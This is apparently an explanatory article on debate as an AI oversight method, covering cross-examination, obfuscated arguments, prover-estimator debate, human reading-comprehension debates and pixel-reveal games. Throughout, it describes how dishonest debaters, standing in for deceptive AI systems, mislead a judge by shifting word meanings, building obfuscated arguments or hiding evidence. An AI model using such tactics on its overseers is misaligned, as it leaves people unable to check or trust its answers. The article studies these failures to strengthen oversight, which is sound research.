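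Barnes and Christiano describe further changes in *Debate update* (December 2020). Dishonest debaters could stall by repeatedly asking the same question, so players now lost a small part of their score when they chose the subject of the next round. The researchers also changed how they scored probabilities. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the player whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gets about 0.03 points more than the honest one when the claim is true but about 7.6 fewer when it is false, so exaggerating loses about 0.12 points on average.

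### Questioning an earlier version of the opponent

The new rounds did not stop debaters from changing what their words meant. In the example about primes, the second claim is true if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, because 5 and 7 are both prime. But then the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice, since it is also one of the three primes up to 5. A debater who already knows which claim is under attack can choose the meaning that makes that claim true.

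The team responded by adding cross-examination. A debater can put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent, frozen at the moment the opponent wrote the statement being questioned, so the copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate. The debater can then quote the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument.

With an AI system, this only requires saving a copy after each statement. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air. The dishonest debater has three options:

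| The copy's answer | How the honest debater uses it |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Argues that an increase does not make the water spill |
| The ice and air | Argues that the total does not increase |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Shows the judge the contradiction |

The copy could also refuse to answer. The honest debater would then rephrase the question and, if the copy still refused, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion. The researchers thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination, but hoped that nobody could build a convincing argument without committing to something specific.

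A debater may ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever answer is most useful. If the copy gives the less common of two answers 30% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This makes inconsistency easy to expose, but it can also hurt a careless honest debater. Someone who gives an odd answer only 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving at least one in ten tries.

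In cross-examination, the opposing debater asks most of the questions. The opponent understands the subject and knows which word the argument depends on, while the judge may know neither. The judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote, so questioning takes up hardly any of the 10 minutes. The judge also doesn't see any pause before an answer, and hiding such pauses is one purpose of the limits on the judge's own questions.

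People cannot save copies of themselves, so the team proposed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the relevant round. The opponent confirms what the statement meant, and they play on from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely.

The second substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team debates while the other waits outside. If the honest debater suspects that the dishonest one has changed the meaning of a word, the dishonest debater's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the point where the word first appeared, and answers the same question as the dishonest debater. The honest debater's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the person who had read less. If the guess is correct, the honest team wins the debate. If the dishonest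 debater's meaning has shifted, the two answers should differ in a predictable way, which makes guessing easier.

The team had not tested this version when it published the rules, and a reader of *Writeup* found a serious problem with it. A guess is right half the time even when the answers give no clue. A dishonest debater with a 20% chance of convincing the judge could therefore raise that chance to 50% by making a groundless accusation. In a simpler version from 2020, the partner answers in the debater's place, knowing only the earlier part of the debate. This gives debaters a reason to write down exactly what they mean as they go.

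### Flaws that neither debater can find

The revised rules depend on an honest debater being able to find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far, and discovered that the honest debater can fail to do this. As the honest debater, Barnes was confident that the distances are equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say which step was the mistake.

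Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is false but neither knows which few of its many steps are wrong.

For example, a simple test can show that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors. For any prime p except 2, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1, so if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave 1. Since 2¹² = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, 2¹² leaves a remainder of 1, and so does 2⁸⁴ = (2¹²)⁷. Therefore 2⁹⁰ = 2⁸⁴ × 2⁶ leaves 64, and 91 is not prime.

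Now suppose the dishonest debater says that 91 is prime. If 91 were not prime, it would have a factor from 2 to 9, so the debater makes four claims: there is no factor from 2 to 3, none from 4 to 5, none from 6 to 7 and none from 8 to 9. The third claim is false because 91 = 7 × 13, and the honest debater sees this at once because the number is small. If the number were the product of two enormous primes, both debaters could still run a quick test and learn that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors.

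The honest debater then has to guess which of the four claims is false. If the guess is wrong, the rest of the debate is about a true claim, and the honest debater loses. If the guess is right, the dishonest debater splits that range into four again. After five rounds, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having reached the flaw. In the earlier example of counting black pixels, the honest debater could always pick the false half, because both debaters could count the pixels in each half.

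Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to work in a real debate, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments that rely on a search for factors. In a more general method, the dishonest debater defends a false statement F by picking a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The dishonest debater can defend each claim in the same way, so ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

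As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They had no reliable way to tell these apart from honest arguments, which can also be long and fail because of one mistake. They wrote out less than half of two honest arguments and already had about 30 claims in each. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim. If an argument depends on 60 claims, each independently 99% likely to be true, it holds only about 55% of the time.

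A dishonest debater can also attack a correct argument by saying that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument makes the same complaint. Checking a few steps rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, since almost all of the steps are true in both.

### Whether judges reached 90%

Neither *Writeup* nor *Debate update* reports that the debates met the 90% target or gives judge accuracy under the revised rules. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

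The team had planned a harder test. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed they could beat trained honest debaters. Judges would get five minutes for the final round. They had to answer all five questions in a reasoning test correctly but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. Barnes expected the honest side to win if its players understood the answer and had practised, but the advertisement predates the test and reports no results. Showing at the 5% significance level that judges were right more than 90% of the time would have taken at least 29 debates, even with no wrong decisions, because judges with a true accuracy of 90% would get 28 in a row right slightly more than 5% of the time.

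By April 2021, Barnes was no longer working on debate. Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done, and described the work as fiddling around with people who pretended to be AI models. The project is therefore better evidence of how dishonest debaters can win than of how often they win.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Obfuscated arguments remained an open problem in 2025, when *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, listed a solution to them among the conditions for debate to work.

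*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a partial solution in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They break down the chosen claim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim the judge can check directly.

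In the last round, the prover's reward is s × (t − p), where p is the estimator's probability, and t is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. The prover sets s to +1 by saying "too low", −1 by saying "too high", and 0 by saying "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the prover makes four claims about a large number, and neither debater knows which one is false. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says "too low", the average reward is

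¾ × (1 − 0.75) + ¼ × (0 − 0.75) = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. The prover can gain only by knowing more than the estimator about where the flaw is, and the method assumes the two have similar abilities. The estimator can therefore resist an obfuscated argument just by being honest about its uncertainty.

In earlier rounds, the prover earns rewards for noticing that the estimator's new probabilities don't fit the old ones. The stakes grow from round to round, so an honest prover who catches a dishonest estimator gains more than they have lost.

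The method requires the prover to be able to answer every smaller claim correctly when it is telling the truth. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, and the bound on how much more it needs rises at least eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time. The estimator also has to adapt to the prover's strategy, and the guarantee applies to average rewards, not every debate.

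The most restrictive condition is stability, which means that small errors about the individual claims can have only a small effect on the conclusion. If the estimator's probability for each claim is off by at most ε, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion must be at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug found that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument needs all of its q claims to be true, ρ equals q.

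A dishonest estimator can exploit an unstable argument. If all four of an honest prover's claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can again say that exactly one is false. This makes the conclusion look false, although the estimator is only 25 percentage points off on each claim. The prover can still come out ahead, but by so little that detecting the difference takes roughly ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds. With four claims per round, a ρ of 4 and five rounds, it takes about 4⁵ = 1,024 debates, which is also the number of claims at the bottom of the argument. With eight claims per round and the same ρ and number of rounds, it would still take about 1,024 debates, but there would be 32,768 claims at the bottom.

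If the prover has no argument that is stable enough, the method tends to reject the answer, even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe because an honest estimator can still compete against false answers. Their July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

Barnes was impressed by the theory but did not think it solved the examples from 2020. Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter explanation of the method, that a judge could always avoid obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one, and that the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same.

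Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest players in the physics debates had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. On the melting ice cube question, for example, an honest player could offer a second argument, which a judge could accept even if unsure about the first. In a glass with straight sides, the pressure at the bottom depends only on the depth of the water. The bottom supports the weight of everything in the glass, and melting does not change that weight, so the pressure and therefore the depth stay the same.

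*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the first attempt to train AI systems with the new method, did not get far enough to test it on obfuscated arguments. It used small language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The provers' smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%.

In reply to Barnes, Irving said he hoped to see more debate experiments with people. Barnes favoured well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and again wanted them to be right very reliably. Barnes argued that if an experiment only has to beat a baseline, it needs so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

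## Measuring who wins: debates about hidden stories

Suppose a group plays ten games and the honest debater wins nine. A judge who flipped a coin would do that well only about 1% of the time, so the judge is probably not guessing. But the true win rate is still very uncertain. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the win rate p at which nine or more wins have a 2.5% chance:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

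This gives p ≈ 0.56 at the lower end. At the upper end, the chance of nine or fewer wins in ten games is 2.5%, so 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.997. The honest debater's true win rate could therefore be anywhere from slightly more than half to almost 100%. If the honest debater won 90 games out of 100, the interval would narrow to 82–95%.

A precise win rate can still mislead. If judges are right in 72% of debates, that isn't evidence that debate helps them when the same judges are right 75% of the time without hearing any arguments. An experimenter needs a comparison condition as well as enough games. The dishonest debaters need practice and a reason to try hard. Judges who report their confidence need a scoring rule that rewards them for reporting it truthfully.

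### Written arguments that did not help

The 72% and 75% figures come from two experiments at New York University. Both used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers for the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, each using at most 500 characters and one to three short quotes from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

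The judges were 194 online workers. They could see the whole story, but only for 90 seconds, so the information gap came from a lack of time. Everyone alternated between three conditions. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing the wrong answer:

| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story only | 63–70% |
| Story and quotes | 72–74% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 68–72% |

Judges benefited from the quotes but not from the arguments. They were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, at least after being misled a few times.

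Neither writer had responded to the other, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the false arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 after a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment.

The replies did not help either. Judges chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotes alone, 72.8% after reading the arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the replies. They chose the wrong answer slightly more often with arguments than without, and abstained on the remaining questions. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, they made mistakes less often, but the arguments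 still made no difference.

Poor writing probably doesn't explain this result. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and replies for quality, and those for wrong answers averaged more than 7 out of 10. They suspected some questions were the problem, such as those about a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible.

The design also made it hard for arguments to help the judge. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from two people who disagree about it. The writer of a false argument faced at most one reply and never had to answer a question from the judge.

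### Debates that the judge could prolong

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection, but their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate.

Nineteen people took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

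The stories averaged 27,700 characters. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotes, which the software highlighted as revealed evidence. The two debaters could together reveal at most 500 characters per round, or about 1.8% of an average story.

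The judge could also write up to 750 characters, for example to ask for a longer quote or to say what was still unconvincing. In pilot debates without this step, judges sometimes still had basic misunderstandings, and debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case was.

Michael and colleagues asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. They did not tell judges to treat one proven lie as decisive, because an honest debater can misread a story. Judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway.

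Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert, who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The consultant could write 1,500 characters per round, including 500 of quotes, so that the judge could receive as much text as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of training an AI system on human ratings, in which the system learns to sound right to someone who cannot check its answers.

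### The same question with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues published a debate and a consultancy on the same question, which they selected as an illustration. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in the story, sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wants to use the agents as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

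In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the first round, the judge gave the correct answer only a 30% chance. The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov takes an invoice he has stolen from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The dishonest debater never explained this, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

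In the consultancy, the only expert defended the wrong answer using the same quote. The judge suspected something was missing and asked what someone on the other side would say. The consultant mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans, but not that Pashkov had left their invoice in the car. After 11 rounds, the judge gave the correct answer a 40% chance and lost.

Under the experiment's scoring rule, log₂(p) − 0.05t, the two judges scored:

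- Debate: log₂(0.99) − 0.05 × 3 ≈ −0.16
- Consultancy: log₂(0.4) − 0.05 × 11 ≈ −1.87

A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, so the 11 rounds of consultancy lowered this judge's score.

The logarithm discourages exaggeration, as in the physics debates, but also excessive caution. Suppose a judge thinks one answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Ignoring the penalty for length, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) ≈ −0.88. Reporting 50% gives −1, and reporting 99% gives about −2.

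Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave to their answer. The scoring did not penalize length, because a penalty would have encouraged a losing debater to lose quickly. The researchers paid judges by the hour regardless of their score, and ranked everyone separately as a judge, an honest debater and a dishonest debater.

### What the opponent added

Over the whole experiment, judges were right more often in debates and needed fewer rounds:

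| | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The published figures are consistent with 130 correct decisions in debates and 71 in consultancies. Those counts give a 95% interval for the difference of roughly zero to 21 percentage points, so debate may have improved accuracy a lot or hardly at all.

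Some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have reached only about 92.5% accuracy.

Debates had fewer rounds than consultancies, but the average debate gave the judge only about 11% less text to read, because two debaters together wrote about 1,300 characters per round and a consultant wrote about 1,000. Consultants still quoted more of the story in each round. Michael and colleagues suggest that they had to because their own claims had little credibility, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent cannot refute it. Irving and colleagues' argument about unspent pixels relies on the same effect.

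Judges believed 40% of the dishonest consultants, so they must have believed about 88% of the honest ones for overall accuracy to be 74%. Adding an honest opponent cut a dishonest expert's chance of convincing the judge from 40% to 16%. But adding a dishonest opponent slightly reduced an honest expert's chance, from about 88% to 84%.

Debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the expert would otherwise lie. If a share q of consultants is dishonest, judge accuracy in consultancy is about 0.88 − 0.28q. Accuracy is 74% at q = 0.5 and matches debate's 84% when q is about one in seven. This is a rough guide, because judges who knew most consultants were honest would probably trust them more.

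Recchia and colleagues point out that experiments in which the expert is wrong half the time also leave out a realistic danger. Real users often know that a system is usually right, so they may defer to it. Some researchers therefore use "open consultancy", in which the expert chooses which answer to defend.

Comparing debate with a single consultant has another weakness. In a debate, the judge hears both sides and each side can attack the other, and Michael and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these two benefits. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used AI debaters and an AI judge, included a condition with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% in debates. Hearing both sides therefore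 accounted for more than half of debate's advantage over a single consultant on hard questions, and for nearly all of it on easy ones.

The judges' confidence was less reliable than their verdicts. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who was right in 84% of debates and always reported 84% confidence would have scored about −0.77 on average, better than the actual average of −0.89. Anyone who used the judges' probabilities to decide which answers to trust would have trusted some too much.

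### Why judges picked the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong and recorded the reasons. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. One session could have several causes:

| Cause | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear honest argument | 9 | 5 |
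| Dishonest side appealed to a false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 5 | 0 |
| Question was faulty | 3 | 1 |
| Judge stopped right after switching sides | 2 | 1 |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |

The early endings are probably the easiest to prevent. In one debate, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater had replied to the other, and gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. The judge explained that there was unlikely to be any follow-up. The researchers suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind. A larger reward for being right might also help, since their scoring rule didn't account for the effort of judging another round.

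Inattention is harder to fix. A second judge could read the finished transcript, or the software could list unanswered arguments, but either would add to the cost of each debate.

Michael and colleagues expect that more skilled honest debaters would miss less of the evidence in the story. But more skilled liars would also find better lies, so accuracy might not improve overall.

One honest debater also hurt their own case by lying. In a debate about whether an officer trusted a woman called Evelyn, this debater said that another woman had shot a prisoner, apparently expecting the lie to help. The dishonest debater then produced quotes that placed only Evelyn and the officer at the scene, and the judge became 99% sure of the wrong answer. A rule that one proven lie loses the debate would have given the same wrong verdict.

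The main problem in consultancies was that only the consultant knew what the story contained. One judge overcame this by noticing a gap between quotes. The story was about people who have their bodies altered to work on other planets, and the judge had to decide what the main benefit was. The consultant, who was arguing for superhuman powers, quoted the words on either side of one phrase but not the phrase itself. The judge insisted on the complete passage, which included the words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge's probability for the correct answer, shorter prison sentences and efficient labour, rose from 60% to 90%. This consultancy took nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues describe its success as unusual. In a debate, an honest opponent could have quoted the missing phrase straight away.

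These categories are partly a matter of opinion, since the researchers assigned them after they knew that the judge had been wrong. The counts, six early endings in 24 debates and two in 25 consultancies, are also too small to show that debates make judges more impatient.

### How many games an experiment needs

The number of games depends mainly on the size of the difference that the experimenter wants to detect. Suppose judge accuracy in consultancy is 74%. For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about this many games in each condition:

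| True judge accuracy in debates | Games per condition |
|---|---|
| 94% | 50 |
| 84% | 260 |
| 79% | 1,130 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes more than four times as many games. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, Michael and colleagues had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of ten points. Experiments that find a significant difference despite a low chance of detecting one tend to overestimate it, because a smaller measured difference would not have been significant. If someone repeats their experiment, we should expect a difference of less than ten points.

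Larger experiments with people take a long time. Michael and colleagues needed almost a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, partly because the debaters had to read a long story before arguing about it. The researchers saved time by having the same two or three people read each story and debate several questions about it.

Using the same story for several games saves reading but can make each game less informative. If m games share a story and their outcomes have a correlation of r, then n games provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For example, with three games per story and a correlation of 0.2, 260 games provide about as much information as 186 independent ones.

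The experimenter should also fix the number of games in advance. Someone who checks the results after every few games and stops as soon as honesty is significantly ahead will too often find an advantage that doesn't exist. Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed at least 200 participants, then recruited 507. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, so no one person's habits could affect more than one result.

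### How far to trust the 84%

Michael and colleagues did not run the two conditions side by side. They collected debates from February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and some participants joined or left in between. By then, the participants had a lot of practice with debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. Part of the difference may therefore come from experience rather than from the presence of an opponent.

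The choice of judges could matter too, since some were much better than others. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged. Michael and colleagues repeated their analysis, adjusting for who was judging, and the difference remained barely significant (p = 0.0487). This adjustment accounts for each judge's general skill, but not for any improvement between February and August.

The games were not independent either. There were almost three debates per story on average, and sometimes several on the same question. If some stories had been much easier to debate than others, results would have varied less within a story than overall, but the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall. Shared stories therefore probably introduced little correlation, but with a p-value this close to 0.05, even a small correlation could make the result non-significant.

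We also cannot tell which change caused the results to differ from those of the earlier experiments, because Michael and colleagues made three changes at once. They hid the story, let debates continue and let judges ask questions. They also chose slightly different questions, so their 84% cannot be compared directly with the 72% in the two-turn experiment. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about this research, also warns that the result comes from a single domain. Judges had no opinion about these stories beforehand, unlike people judging a political or moral question.

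The greatest doubt is whether the dishonest debaters argued as well as they could have. Competitive debaters are used to defending whichever side they are given, so they were probably better liars than most people. But they may still have missed the best lies or given up too easily, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. A missed lie is harder to detect than evidence that an honest debater missed, which anyone can find by rereading the story. Someone has to invent the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

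An experimenter could test this by taking debates that the dishonest side lost and restarting them from the middle. New dishonest debaters would study the transcript, plan a better story, and continue against the original honest debater in front of a new judge. A control group would restart the same debates with the original dishonest debaters, since some losses would turn into wins by chance. If the new debaters won much more often than the original ones, the 84% would partly reflect the original debaters' failure to think of better lies in time.

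## What best play achieves when the judge sees little

New dishonest debaters can uncover a better lie, but they can't show that no better lie exists. Showing that requires searching through the possible lies or proving that honesty beats all of them. Researchers have tried searching in games small enough for a computer to play well, and proving theorems about idealised judges, in both cases with a program in place of the human judge.

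### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In the wordless game that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018, the hidden pictures came from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received a few pixels and gave each digit from 0 to 9 a score. The researchers trained it on random pixels from the pen strokes and then kept it fixed. It gave the true digit the highest score 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

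In each debate, the honest player claimed the true digit and the dishonest player claimed a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel until the judge had seen four or six, and the player whose digit the judge scored higher won. The pixels were genuine, so the dishonest player could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

A program chose the moves for both sides using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that have worked best so far. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move. If a digit has 100 stroke pixels, there are about 860 billion possible sequences of six reveals, so the program only approximated best play, but it tested far more lies than a person could.

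The program played nine games for each picture, one for each false digit, and the dishonest side won if any of the lies succeeded. The honest player still won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. These figures can be compared with the judge's accuracy on random pixels, because in that test too the true digit had to outscore all nine others.

The dishonest player did much better without having to commit to one digit. In a second version of the game, it won if the judge's highest score went to any wrong digit:

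| Pixels shown | Order of play | Honest win rate, no commitment | Honest win rate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player first | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Honest player second | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player first | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Honest player second | 81.5% | 90.4% |

If the picture shows a 5, a liar who hasn't committed to a digit can steer the judge towards a 6 or an 8, depending on which parts of the 5 the honest player has already revealed. Once the liar has claimed an 8, they have to keep arguing for it, even if the honest player's pixels make a 6 more plausible. In the human cat-or-dog game, the coin flip also commits the liar to an animal, but they can still change the details.

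Most of the lies that worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the players could reveal only pixels on the pen strokes. Most strokes of a 5 would also fit an 8, so to disprove the 8, the honest player would have to reveal a black background pixel where the 8 needs another stroke, which the rules did not allow.

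### Whether the opponent is what helps

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. It did not test whether a single player choosing the pixels would have helped the judge just as much.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, adds this comparison. The researchers divided each picture into 36 cells and let the judge see four. They used pictures of digits and clothing and small photographs, plus versions of all three altered to remove the simplest differences between classes.

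In their consultancy, one player names a class, such as "3" or "shirt", and reveals all four cells. The player names whichever class it can get the judge to score highest. Nobody assigns it a wrong answer, unlike in most consultancy experiments with people. In the debates with the fixed judge, the first player also names a class, but an opponent reveals two of the four cells and tries to lower that class's score. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so a computer can work out exact best play against a fixed judge.

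The researchers could also weaken a player by making it choose at random among its k best options. When k is 1, the player makes the best move. When k is at its maximum, it reveals random cells, and the consultant names the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 choices.

The table shows how often the first player named the true class in front of a judge that had learned only from random cells. The debate column is for games in which the players alternated single cells:

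| Pictures | Consultancy, random cells | Consultancy, best play | Debate, best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The better the consultant played, the less often it named the true class, while the results for debate stayed close to those for random cells. The researchers explain that a strong consultant finds rare combinations of cells that the judge badly misreads. An opponent who chooses half of the cells can stop the consultant from building one.

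This benefit is real but smaller than the theory of debate predicts. Even when the researchers picked the best level of play for each method, debate beat the average over random cells by at most 2.9 percentage points. That average is a much harder baseline to beat than the one from 2018. On ordinary digits, the judge was 60.6% accurate with a single random set of cells and 93.5% accurate when averaging over all the sets, without any opponent.

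Judge accuracy also makes the 2018 result look less impressive. On ordinary digits under best play, the judge was right 89–90% of the time in debates and 90% in consultancies. A player with no opponent, trying only to get a high score, therefore helped the judge about as much as two players arguing. The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% in 2018 shows that chosen pixels can be much more informative than random ones, but it doesn't show that an opponent is needed to make them more informative.

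Random cells work well here because most parts of a picture provide some evidence about what it shows. The researchers point out that random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about it, so averaging over random quotes would probably help much less in the debates about hidden stories.

### A judge that knows how the players chose

A judge that has learned only from random cells is easy to exploit because it treats a carefully chosen cell like any other. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) describes another digit game with the same problem, in which the researchers strengthened the judge by finding the extra pixels that most reduced its confidence in the true digit.

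In the second half of the LessWrong experiment, the judge learned from the games themselves. After each batch of games, the researchers adjusted it towards the true classes, and the players then searched for their best moves against the new judge. The judge could also see which class the first player had named. Judge accuracy was as follows, with ranges covering three scoring rules for the opponent:

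| Method | Digits | Clothing, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two cells per turn | 93.3–94.1% | 75.3–76.1% |
| Debate, one cell per turn | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

Debate's advantage had largely disappeared, and debates with more turns did clearly worse. The researchers found no clear explanation for this second result. The judge had learned to accept the first player's claim almost every time. This worked because the judge still gave low scores to claims that clearly didn't fit the cells, so most lies didn't help the player who told them.

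Irving and colleagues deliberately avoided training the judge together with the players, because such training uses the true answers, which nobody knows in the situations debate is meant for. The LessWrong researchers accept that their trained judge is unrealistic, but they used it to find out why debate helps. If debate helps only judges who don't understand how the players chose the evidence, explaining this to the judge might help as much as adding an opponent.

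In the form of debate that researchers intend for AI, both debaters may give the same answer. Under one scoring rule, the opponent also named a class and could copy the first player's. The two often agreed, and when they agreed, neither had any reason to reveal useful cells. When the judge could not see the claims, its accuracy on digits was about 58%, slightly worse than with random cells. The researchers suggest that the opponent should name its class only after all the cells are visible. Human experiments avoid this problem by assigning the debaters opposite sides.

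None of these games involves language. The researchers tried a minimal substitute by letting the players attach a one-bit message to each cell, but this barely changed accuracy. They suspect that arguments matter little to a judge who lacks evidence but has enough time to think, because that judge could work out the arguments alone. Arguments should help more when the judge has the evidence but can't process all of it.

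That would be a problem for experiments that rely on an information gap, since they may test debate where it helps least. But a one-bit message is a poor substitute for a sentence. A human judge already knows what "ear" means, whereas the network had to learn a meaning for each bit from scratch. The judge also could not ask the players questions.

### Three fuses and ten fuses

In a simple enough model, we can work out when truth wins without playing any games. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a world as a list of features. The debaters know all the features and take turns revealing one, up to N each. The model leaves out lies about single features, because the judge could check a disputed feature and penalise the liar. The judge starts with correct probabilities, updates them after each reveal, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer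 to the final estimate.

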